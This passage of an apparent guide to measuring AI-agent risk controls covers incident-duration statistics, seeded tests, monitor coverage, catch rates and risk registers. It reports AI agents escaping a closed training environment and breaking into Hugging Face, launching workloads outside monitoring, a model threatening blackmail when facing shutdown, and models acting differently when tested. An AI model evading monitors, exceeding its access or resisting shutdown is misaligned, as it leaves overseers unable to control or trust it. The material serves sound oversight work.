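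Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the mean moved in the wrong direction about a third of the time. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, she points out that even a company with thousands of incidents sometimes got the wrong answer. She concludes that organisations don't need MTTR and should study individual incidents in depth.

*Measuring Incident Duration*, a published analysis with its code, accepts the criticism of the mean but argues that abandoning duration altogether is a mistake. It asks how large an improvement has to be, and how many incidents a company needs, before the improvement becomes visible. The simulated durations follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most incidents are short and a few are very long, with a median of 70 minutes and one in 20 lasting more than nine hours.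 The analysis compares geometric means, which average the logarithms and convert the result back into minutes. (For the payments company's five events, the geometric mean is 95 minutes.)

| Real reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A 10% reduction in durations lowers the average logarithm by 0.105. With 100 incidents in each group, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is 0.177, so chance can easily hide the improvement. Halving durations lowers the average logarithm by 0.693, almost four times the standard error. With 4,000 incidents in each group, the standard error falls to 0.028, and even the 10% reduction is detectable. According to the analysis, collecting those two groups would take 80 years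 at 100 incidents a year.

More data may not help if the longest cases are extreme enough. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) suggests asking whether most of an organisation's total impact comes from many short incidents or a few long ones. If it comes from a few long ones, durations may follow a power law, a distribution with so many extreme values that the average of past incidents can be a poor guide to the true average. The post gives the opinion that this is generally the case and that trends in MTTR are worthless. The power-law claim is less certain than the simulation results, because a few incidents can also dominate the total in lognormal data.

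These studies deal with the time to resolve outages, but the same statistics apply to detection times if they are at least as uneven, and the payments company's five detection times are more so. Even if they varied only as much as the simulated outages, the company would need roughly a sixfold change between two quarters with five events each before it could rule out chance. It could therefore notice the effect of replacing a weekly review with a monitor that works in minutes, but it couldn't tell whether new settings made the monitor 10% faster. The median describes a quarter well, but it is also a weak basis for claiming a trend. Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile performed poorly too, according to the summary of his report in *Measuring Incident Duration*.

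### Events that nobody has found yet

All of these statistics leave out events that remain undetected. Suppose the longest of the five errors began on 1 March and nobody had found it by the end of the quarter. The company's report on 31 March would have given an MTTD of 39 minutes. On 15 April, a new analyst searching old customer records finds the error, 45 days after it began, which raises the quarter's MTTD to nine days. Judged by that number, she would appear to have made detection more than 300 times slower, even though she ended an error that could have continued for years.

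Time-to-detection data are subject to what statisticians call right truncation. An event enters the data only if someone detects it before the cut-off date, which leaves out long delays, especially for recent events. An error that began on 24 March can appear in a report on 31 March only if someone detected it within seven days. The latest month will therefore tend to look better than earlier ones even if nothing has changed.

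The company can compare months fairly by grouping events by the month in which they began and allowing each event the same time to be found. For example, at the end of June, it could compare January with March by counting only errors found within 90 days of starting. It should label the result "found within 90 days", because the method leaves out errors that take longer to find. Data from the earliest periods can also be incomplete. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* excluded breaches that occurred before states made notification compulsory, because the missing reports from those years would have created a false upward trend.

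Seeded tests, which are harmless events planted at a known time, avoid truncation because the company knows about even the ones that nobody detects. Suppose staff plant 20 wrong account numbers in dummy customer records and wait 30 days. Two hours after planting them, staff have to withdraw two that nobody has found, because an engineer needs those records for something else.

| Time since planting | Detected so far | Withdrawn so far | Estimated share still undetected |
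|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 day | 15 | 2 | 20% |
| 7 days | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| 30 days | 16 | 2 | 13% |

Plotting the last column against time gives a survival curve, named after its use in medical research to show how many patients are still alive. The withdrawn events are censored, which means the company knows only that they lasted at least two hours. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts them until they were withdrawn. After an hour, eight of the 20 errors remained undetected, or 40%. The withdrawal of two left six, and staff or monitors found three of those by the end of the day, so the estimate becomes 40% × 3/6 = 20%. One of the last three was found within a week, which gives 20% × 2/3, or about 13%.

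Discarding the withdrawn errors would have given 2 out of 18, or 11%, and counting them as never detected would have given 4 out of 20, or 20%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate lies between the two, and it is sound as long as the withdrawn errors were no easier or harder to find than the others. As far as anyone knows, they were chosen arbitrarily.

The median detection time is where the curve crosses 50%, somewhere between ten minutes and an hour. Calculating the mean would require guessing when someone would have found the last two errors. Seeded tests also let a company with few real events run enough trials to compare two monitors. But staff plant only the errors they can imagine, and a planted error that looks unlike a real one may be much easier to find.

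### Problems that people find before monitors do

Real incidents show how much monitors miss, because people have to find the problems that monitors don't. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Sidhu and colleagues cite this study for the finding that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Its sample contains hundreds of thousands of incidents linked to services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use GPT models. The researchers compared these with an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's cloud services more generally.

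In the comparison group, people reported only 13.7% of incidents. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), so it seems unlikely that they missed more incidents simply because engineers had made them less sensitive. Chen and colleagues point out that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, against 74 for other services.

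Engineers also tended to respond more slowly when a person, rather than a monitor, reported the incident. Monitors' reports often included a link to a troubleshooting guide and usually reached the right team at once, while engineers more often had to forward people's reports to another team. On average, generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents, though this was partly because they were harder to fix. Chen and colleagues give only relative times because Microsoft does not release the actual ones.

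The 38.3% may not apply to the payments company, because most of the incidents were service failures, such as slow responses or models that would not deploy. Of the severe incidents studied closely, 14.5% involved invalid output, the category closest to a wrong refund and one that users often report. The study records who detected an incident but not how long it had been going on. It also excludes incidents that were still active and necessarily omits those that neither people nor monitors had found.

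Even when a monitor detects a problem, its settings can delay the alert. One of the Microsoft monitors raises an alert if more than 4% of requests have failed in the past hour. If traffic is steady and a fault suddenly makes 8% of requests fail, the hourly average takes 30 minutes to reach 4%. A fault that makes 3% of requests fail will never trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold or shortening the period would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

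### How quickly the harm becomes permanent

Whether 30 minutes is too long depends on what the agent is doing. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agents, so a company has reason to pay for very fast detection only where it makes a difference. The answers vary widely even within the payments company:

| Agent's action | When the harm becomes hard to undo | Does detection within 20 minutes help? |
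|---|---|---|
| Enters a refund for the daily bank transfer | When the transfer leaves at the end of the day | Yes, unless the agent entered it just beforehand |
| Sends an instant payout | Within seconds | Only by preventing further payouts |
| Changes a customer's bank details | At the next payment, perhaps weeks later | Yes, unless a payment is due at once |
| Deletes records that the company backs up | When the last good backup expires, after 30 days | Yes |
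| Emails one customer's data to another | As soon as the recipient reads it | Rarely |

A single target of 20 minutes would be needlessly strict for the deleted records and useless for the instant payout. The 45-day error lasted longer than a 30-day backup is kept, so if it had been a deletion, the company could not have recovered the data.

The agent's speed also matters, as it did with the repeated $400 refunds. An agent that deletes a record every second will have removed 1,200 after 20 minutes, and restoring them from a backup may erase legitimate changes that customers have made since. For each kind of action, the company can estimate the harm per minute and the point at which the harm becomes permanent, then use both to set a separate target for time to detection.

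### Checks before, during and after an action

For the instant payout, only a check that finishes before the payment leaves can prevent the loss. The agent has to wait for this check, so it needs to be fast. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a program that examines the structure of an agent's plan, meaning which tools the agent would use and how. The program's median delay was about 0.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, whereas an agent's turn often takes hundreds or thousands of milliseconds. But it can't distinguish a harmful plan from a harmless one that uses the same tools in the same way, such as a $400 refund from a $40 refund.

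An AI model acting as a judge can examine the meaning of an action as well as its form, but it is much slower than fixed rules. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses rules for most decisions and calls a judge only when they are not enough. Each call takes 1.2 seconds on average. Because only 3.1% of action decisions needed the judge, the average delay was 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if it had examined every action. A customer would not notice the average delay, but one whose case went to the judge would wait more than a second.

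Slower judges may have to run while the agent keeps working. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict took 33 seconds per call, while the agents' turns took between 5.8 and 30 seconds. If the fastest agent did not wait, it could complete five more turns before the verdict on its first one arrived. The study also tested a method that reads the agent's internal calculations in millionths of a second, but a company that rents its model from an outside provider usually has no access to those calculations.

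Agents work at such different speeds that minutes can be a misleading unit for checks during a run. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for agents that break their rules, counts how many steps early or late a monitor intervenes. It distinguishes monitors that allow early intervention from those that only help work out afterwards what happened. The payments company could record both steps, to show how much the agent did before detection, and minutes, to show whether the money had left.

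Some checks during a run look for a pattern across several steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when small deviations add up. The monitors added only microseconds per step, and on 2,823 agent runs they worked best on failures that developed over time, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop. They were weak at detecting that an agent had absorbed corrupted content. Adding a content check raised their detection score for this from 0.28 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect, but it made no difference on some systems because the corruption left the visible text unchanged. Such a monitor would have little evidence for detecting a wrong refund that takes one step and looks normal.

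Checks that run after the action can take longer and cover many runs. AI providers already review collected logs periodically to find failures that their real-time filters miss, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. At the payments company, a nightly comparison of all changed bank details could reveal that 30 customers now share one account, even though each individual change looked ordinary. If errors occur evenly through the day, a nightly check adds 12 hours to the average detection time and up to 24 in the worst case. That is often soon enough for changed bank details but too late to stop an instant payout.

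The company should calculate detection times only from errors that got past the checks before the action, and count blocked mistakes separately. Suppose the permission limit had also blocked four mistaken refunds in the quarter, each within a second. Adding them to the five events would cut the median from 20 minutes to five, even though the company had not detected any error sooner.

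## Measuring whether a control works

A monitor can detect errors within minutes and still prevent little harm. It may check only some of the records, miss most of the errors in those it checks, or raise alerts that nobody reads until the money has gone. The payments company has to measure each of these problems separately to find out which is happening.

### Four questions about one control

The monitor for changed bank details is one example. If the agents write 1,000 wrong account numbers over several years, the company wants to correct each one before a payment goes to that account.

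| Question | Invented answer | Errors the company can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist, and is it running? | Yes | 1,000 |
| Does it cover the activity? | It checks the records that contain 95% of the errors | 950 |
| Does it catch the event? | It raises an alert for 80% of those | 760 |
| Does the response arrive in time? | Staff correct 70% of those before the next payment | 532 |

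The monitor covers 95% of the errors and catches 80% of those, and the staff response stops 70% of the errors caught. Together they stop about 53% of all the errors (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.53). If staff measured their response on all the covered errors, including those the monitor missed, they would get 56%. Multiplying 56% by the coverage and catch rates would count the missed errors twice and give a total of 43%.

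Coverage is easy to overstate because companies usually measure it as a share of activity rather than of errors. Suppose the monitor sees 95% of runs, but the other 5% use an old import tool and produce 20% of the errors. The monitor then covers only 80% of the errors, and the total falls to 45%.

Monitoring coverage also depends on which activity is measured. OpenAI said in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside its monitoring, according to IT Brief Australia. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. A coverage figure for coding traffic could not have revealed that gap. Agents can also create gaps themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves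 out of being monitored* (2026) describes several cases in which OpenAI monitored an agent but not a workload the agent had launched.

A slow response can undo the benefit of detecting a problem quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors took about 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached the internet from a closed training environment. The automatic stop failed, and staff halted the run by hand about two and a half hours after the detection, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*.

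One test of a real product makes it possible to separate coverage from catch rate. The product is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) makes most of the approval decisions that a user would otherwise make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions and edits inside the user's own project skip the classifier because they are harmless or easy to review.

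BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the tasks were deliberately unclear about what the agent was allowed to do. Auto mode blocked 27 of the agent's 142 unauthorised actions (19%). The published rates imply that 91 of the 142 (64%) reached auto mode's classifier, which blocked 30% of them. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have stopped only 64% of the unauthorised actions in this test.

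### Seeded tests and replays

Seeded tests can measure a control's catch rate as well as its speed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large seeded test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, where they had to approve or refuse the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

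Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because their own code was not at risk, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Even so, a company that lists "an employee approves every change" as a control has good reason to test how often employees refuse.

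A catch rate applies only to the kind of event in the test. Anthropic found that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true figure for such actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. These cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The stress test's miss rate was higher, at 81%, because it used deliberately chosen borderline cases. The payments company could not learn from any of these rates how often its own monitor misses a wrong account number.

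A company can also run the recorded events of a past incident through its current monitors to see whether and when they would respond. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident. According to Diario TI, its new monitors raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did the reconstruction itself, and no independent check has been published.

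Replays use real events, but the engineers who built the new monitors already knew what those events looked like. The recorded agents also can't react to what the new monitors or staff do. And a replay assumes that the monitor is running in the right place, an assumption that failed in July. OpenAI has some evidence that tests based on old failures help with new ones. It turned incidents involving a long-running model into tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

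### Zero misses in 50 tests

Suppose the payments company plants 50 wrong account numbers and the monitor catches all of them. The observed miss rate is zero, but a monitor that misses one error in a hundred would usually catch all 50 too. The company needs to know how high the true miss rate could be.

If the monitor misses a share *p* of such errors, and the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

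(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

So the company can rule out miss rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. There is a shortcut called the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The equation then becomes 50*p* = 3, which gives 3/50, or 6%. After *n* tests without a miss, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. (For zero near misses in 40,000 runs, the rule gives 0.75 per 10,000, slightly below the earlier limit of 0.9, which came from a two-sided interval.)

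Repeating a test adds less information than running a different one. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or 0.4%. But if one attempt at a scenario fails, the other nine are likely to fail as well. A safer upper bound on the chance that a new scenario of the same kind would succeed is 3/72, or about 4%.

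### Harm with and without the control

Seeded tests show how many planted errors a control stops. They don't show how much real harm it prevents, because the errors that get through may be larger than the ones it catches. The definition of control effectiveness uses harm directly:

effectiveness = 1 − (harm rate with the control ÷ harm rate without it)

Many companies would estimate a control's effectiveness by comparing the periods before and after they introduced it. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), a paper on measuring the risk of AI agents in finance, gives the example of an approval process that reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, for an effectiveness of 80%. Its formula uses counts instead of rates. If the agents ran 500,000 times in the first year and 200,000 times in the second, the rate fell only from 2 to 1 per 10,000 runs, and the effectiveness based on rates is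 50%.

Even a comparison of rates can mislead if anything else changed at the same time. Suppose the payments company starts checking every refund against the original payment, and the recorded rate of wrong refunds that reach customers falls from 6 to 2 per 10,000 runs.

| What else changed | True rate without the control | True rate with the control | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 67% |
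| A new AI model makes half as many mistakes | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| A third of runs are now simple requests that never go wrong | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Staff now record only half of the wrong refunds | 6 | 4 | 33% |

If the new model and the simple requests arrived together, the rate would have fallen to 2 without the check. The check would then have achieved nothing, even though the company saw a fall of two thirds.

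A better method is to apply the check to a random half of refunds and compare the halves over the same weeks. The model, the workload and the reporting then affect both halves equally. This leaves some refunds unchecked, which may be acceptable for small amounts but not for large ones. For large refunds, the company still has to estimate the harm rate without the control. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly acknowledges that controls that block actions limit what OpenAI can learn about how its models would behave without them.

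A control's effect is harder to measure when users choose the control themselves. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That would be a 62% reduction if the two groups were comparable, but users chose the mode, possibly to suit the task. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems detect in each mode.

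### Why most alerts are false

When harmful runs are rare, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the company's agents make 100,000 runs, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

- real problems flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- false alarms: 99,980 × 0.005 = about 500
- total alerts: 518

Only 18 of the 518 alerts are real, so the monitor's precision is 3.5%. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add two real alerts, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would remove 250 false ones and almost double the precision.

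Precision also depends on how often the agents cause harm. If only ten runs are harmful, the same monitor still produces about 500 false alerts but only nine real ones. Its precision falls to 1.8% even though the monitor is no worse and the agents are safer. A manager who sees precision fall should therefore check the number of harmful runs before asking engineers to adjust the monitor.

Adjusting a control to block fewer ordinary actions can make it miss more dangerous ones. Anthropic's classifier makes a quick first decision and then reconsiders anything it has flagged. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught, raising the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

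The data-software company Snowflake found similarly few real alerts when it reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous and 561 as authorised engineering or security work. Two were possible detections, and 26 needed more context. The detector's precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 unresolved cases turn out to be real. Many of the false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing defences.

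These figures don't measure the catch rate, because they cover only the 610 sessions that the detector flagged. The reviews would have the same results whether the 21 confirmed cases were the only dangerous sessions in the company, which would mean the detector caught all of them, or there were another 189 that it didn't flag, which would mean it caught 10%.

To estimate the catch rate, someone has to check what the detector let through. In a separate evaluation, which included about 12,000 records of agent use by engineering staff, Snowflake had three AI models review every record, including those the detector had judged harmless. People then examined the cases where the models disagreed. This could support an estimate of the catch rate, although Snowflake's account doesn't include one. However, people would not see an error that all three models overlooked, because the models would not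 disagree about it.

Reviewing a random sample takes fewer resources. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that its first filter doesn't flag to the next stage of review. In the example above, however, the monitor missed two harmful runs among the more than 99,000 it didn't flag, and a 5% sample would have a 90% chance of missing both (0.95 × 0.95). Seeded tests are better for measuring the catch rate for rare events, but random samples can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

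### An experiment with detection and repair

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested detection and response together. Its system, Agent Incident Response, checks an agent's work after each step, using only the rules for the tool the agent has just used. Each rule describes in plain language what counts as an incident and how to fix it. The agent itself inspects its surroundings and decides whether an incident has occurred. If it has, the agent follows the remedy, abandons the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

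The experiment used three agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. Xiao and colleagues gave them risky tasks and counted only the tasks that led to an incident, because the agents sometimes refused a task or failed to carry it out.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Average time to detect | Average time to respond |
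|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

These catch rates are high, but the system often detected the code agent's incidents too late to undo the harm. The paper treats the harm as irreversible in 18 of the 25 kinds of risky coding task, which accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. The system could contain and repair only the other 122, or 22%. For example, it detected all 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online, but only after the files were public. Checks after each step would also come too late for the payments company's instant payouts.

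The new rules are meant to prevent further incidents. When Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of 100 coding tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Because the model and the tasks stayed the same, this comparison avoids the confounding described above. But the agent had written the rules in response to those tasks, so the fall doesn't show how well they would work on other tasks.

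When the researchers removed the written remedies and let the browser agent work out its own response, its success rate in repairing the damage fell from 98% to 77%.

The system raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 6%, or 6,000 false alarms in 100,000 runs. The system also raised none in 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent failed to finish 27 of those. The checks made safe tasks take at least 40% longer.

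The main limitation is that Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the test collections' own lists of risks, so the rules were almost certain to cover the incidents in the test. A real company has no such list. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent, and was 96% for the robot. The agent also checks its own work, so the misunderstanding that caused an incident may stop it from noticing the incident.

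### Controls that fail together

Two separate controls can have the same problem. Suppose the payments company's monitor and a second checking program each miss 10% of wrong account numbers. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% of errors get past both. That is correct only if the second program is as good at catching the errors that the monitor missed as it is at catching all the others. The general formula is:

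share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose both programs compare the new account number with the agent's summary of what the customer asked for. In 8% of the errors, the agent misread the customer's message, so its summary contains the same wrong number and both programs pass the error. Together they miss just over 8% of the errors, about eight times the figure from the multiplication.

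In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they refused only six. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the simplest explanation is that the commands the classifier missed often seemed harmless to people too. A company that relies on reviewers to catch what its monitor misses should therefore test them on those cases.

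Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same component. If two checking programs read from the same log and the log stops, neither will raise an alert. Engineers can reduce shared weaknesses by giving controls different information. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't mislead it. A separate program scans the files and web pages the agent reads, which the classifier doesn't see. Anthropic plausibly argues that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either one, but it gives no figure for how often both fail on the same attack.

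### Agents that recognise a test

Staff can test the monitor without involving the agent, for example by planting a wrong account number in a dummy record. Testing whether an agent respects a warning or a permission limit is harder, because the company has to put the agent in a staged situation and the agent may recognise it as a test.

AI models have been good at recognising tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which models had to tell records of tests from records of real use. On records of agents' work, the best model scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently as a result.

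A model may behave better when it detects a possible test. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never threatened blackmail in a fictional scenario where it faced being shut down. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals for ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes made the threat, according to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*. Suppressing those signals may have changed the model in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove that detecting a possible test was enough to prevent the threat.

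OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a study published in November 2026, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

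This may be because the models misjudged the purpose of the test. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help a company choose between two models even though it gave the wrong failure rate for both.

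Other research has found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. However, what a model says is an imperfect guide to whether it has recognised a test. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

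Telling a model about monitoring can also change its answers. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas with two choices and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Most of the models were old and none was doing real work, so the effect on current agents could be very different. If current agents do respond this way, they may make more errors in the activity that a company doesn't monitor, and a coverage figure based on runs would then overstate the protection.

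The company can't rule out that agents behave differently in tests than in real work, but it can check for signs that they do. It can compare agents' behaviour in staged cases with their behaviour in similar real ones, and report test results separately for runs in which the agent mentioned a test. If either comparison shows a large gap, the company shouldn't use the test's failure rate as an estimate of the real one.

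### What independent testing adds

The team that runs a monitor knows which errors it was built to find and usually wants a good score. A tester from outside the team can plant errors the team didn't think of, run the test without warning, and decide what counts as a miss.

Outside testers can also keep some of their tests secret. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had got past the auto mode classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The updated version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Repeating only the attacks Anthropic already had would not have shown whether the classifier had improved in general or only on those cases.

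An assessor's access matters as much as its independence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and private information about how it monitored its agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started such an operation on a small scale, but couldn't have made it highly resistant to being shut down. An outsider with only the public versions of the models would have had much less evidence on either point.

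The companies could not veto the final report, but they could remove private information about themselves, and any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it. METR also says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its main assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, even by an independent evaluator. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

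The payments company can do something similar on a small scale by having its internal auditors, or an outside firm, plant the errors and count the misses. It should agree in advance that the testers will report all their findings to the board. Otherwise the monitoring team could end a test that was going badly, and the board would see only favourable results.

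## The share of risks mitigated

Testing a single control properly requires planted errors, a comparison group and preferably an outside tester. A board that oversees dozens of controls usually wants one number for all of them, and a common choice is the share of known risks that the company has mitigated. Diligent, which sells risk-management software, describes this as the "percentage of identified risks successfully addressed within target timeframes". The result depends on what counts as "addressed" and which risks the company has identified.

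### Four meanings of "mitigated"

A risk register is usually a table with one row for each risk. The template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, has columns for the risk's description, likelihood, impact, owner and status, and for the chosen response and its cost. One of the payments company's rows might read: "An agent writes the wrong bank account number into a customer's record, and the company pays a stranger."

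The company scores 90% because it counts eighteen of the twenty rows in its register as mitigated. Under a stricter definition of "mitigated", the score is much lower.

| Meaning of "mitigated" | Evidence | Risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control assigned | The register names a control and an owner | 18 | 90% |
| Control installed | The control is running | 15 | 75% |
| Control tested | Staff have tested it and recorded the result | 9 | 45% |
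| Risk within tolerance | Tests show that the residual risk is no higher than the company accepts | 6 | 30% |

The row for wrong bank details counts as "assigned" when a manager writes "build a monitor" in the response column, although the risk to customers hasn't changed. It counts as "installed" when the monitor goes live, and as "tested" once staff have planted some errors, even if the monitor missed half of them. Suppose wrong bank details would cost $200,000 a year without the monitor, and the company will tolerate $50,000. The monitor and the staff who respond to it stop about 53% of the errors. If all the errors cost the same, the remaining ones cost about $94,000 a year, nearly twice the limit.

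The board needs the "within tolerance" figure to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because no other figure shows this, but many registers lack the data to calculate it. NIST's template includes the risk before the response and treats the risk afterwards as an optional addition. A company that uses the template unchanged can count its installed controls but has no column that shows whether they worked.

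An organisation can also respond to a risk without mitigating it. Barrett and colleagues list three other options, which are to transfer the risk (for example, to an insurer), avoid it, or accept it. Some measures count acceptance as a success. Diligent's "time to mitigation", for instance, runs until "resolution or acceptance", so a manager can end it by accepting the risk. If the payments company accepts its two remaining risks, it can raise its score from 90% to 100% either by counting them as dealt with or by leaving them out of the total.

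### Counting risks and counting losses

Even with a strict definition, the percentage gives every risk the same weight. Suppose the company's new business-accounts team has a separate register of ten risks, with a total expected annual loss of $1 million. Expected annual loss is the average over many years, or roughly how often something happens in a year multiplied by what it costs each time. Nine of the risks are small, such as duplicate reminders and misspelled names, and account for $10,000 each. The tenth is that an agent sends a whole day's payouts twice, and it accounts for the other $910,000.

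| What the team does | Share of risks eliminated | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates the nine small risks | 90% | $90,000 (9%) |
| Eliminates the large risk | 10% | $910,000 (91%) |
| Halves the large risk | 0% | $455,000 (45.5%) |

Halving the large risk prevents five times as much loss as eliminating all the others, but it does not increase the number of risks counted as mitigated. A manager with a target of 90% therefore has more incentive to fix the misspelled names than to reduce the large risk.

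The company could count only its most important risks. LogicManager's *How To Measure Risk Management KPI & Metrics*, a software vendor's guide, lists the "percentage of key risks mitigated" as a measure. If the double payout is the only key risk here, the company scores 0% for eliminating the other nine, which is more accurate. But someone has to decide which risks are key, and a risk just below that threshold gets no weight.

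The alternative is to weight every risk by its expected loss:

residual loss = sum of [inherent loss × (1 − control effectiveness)]

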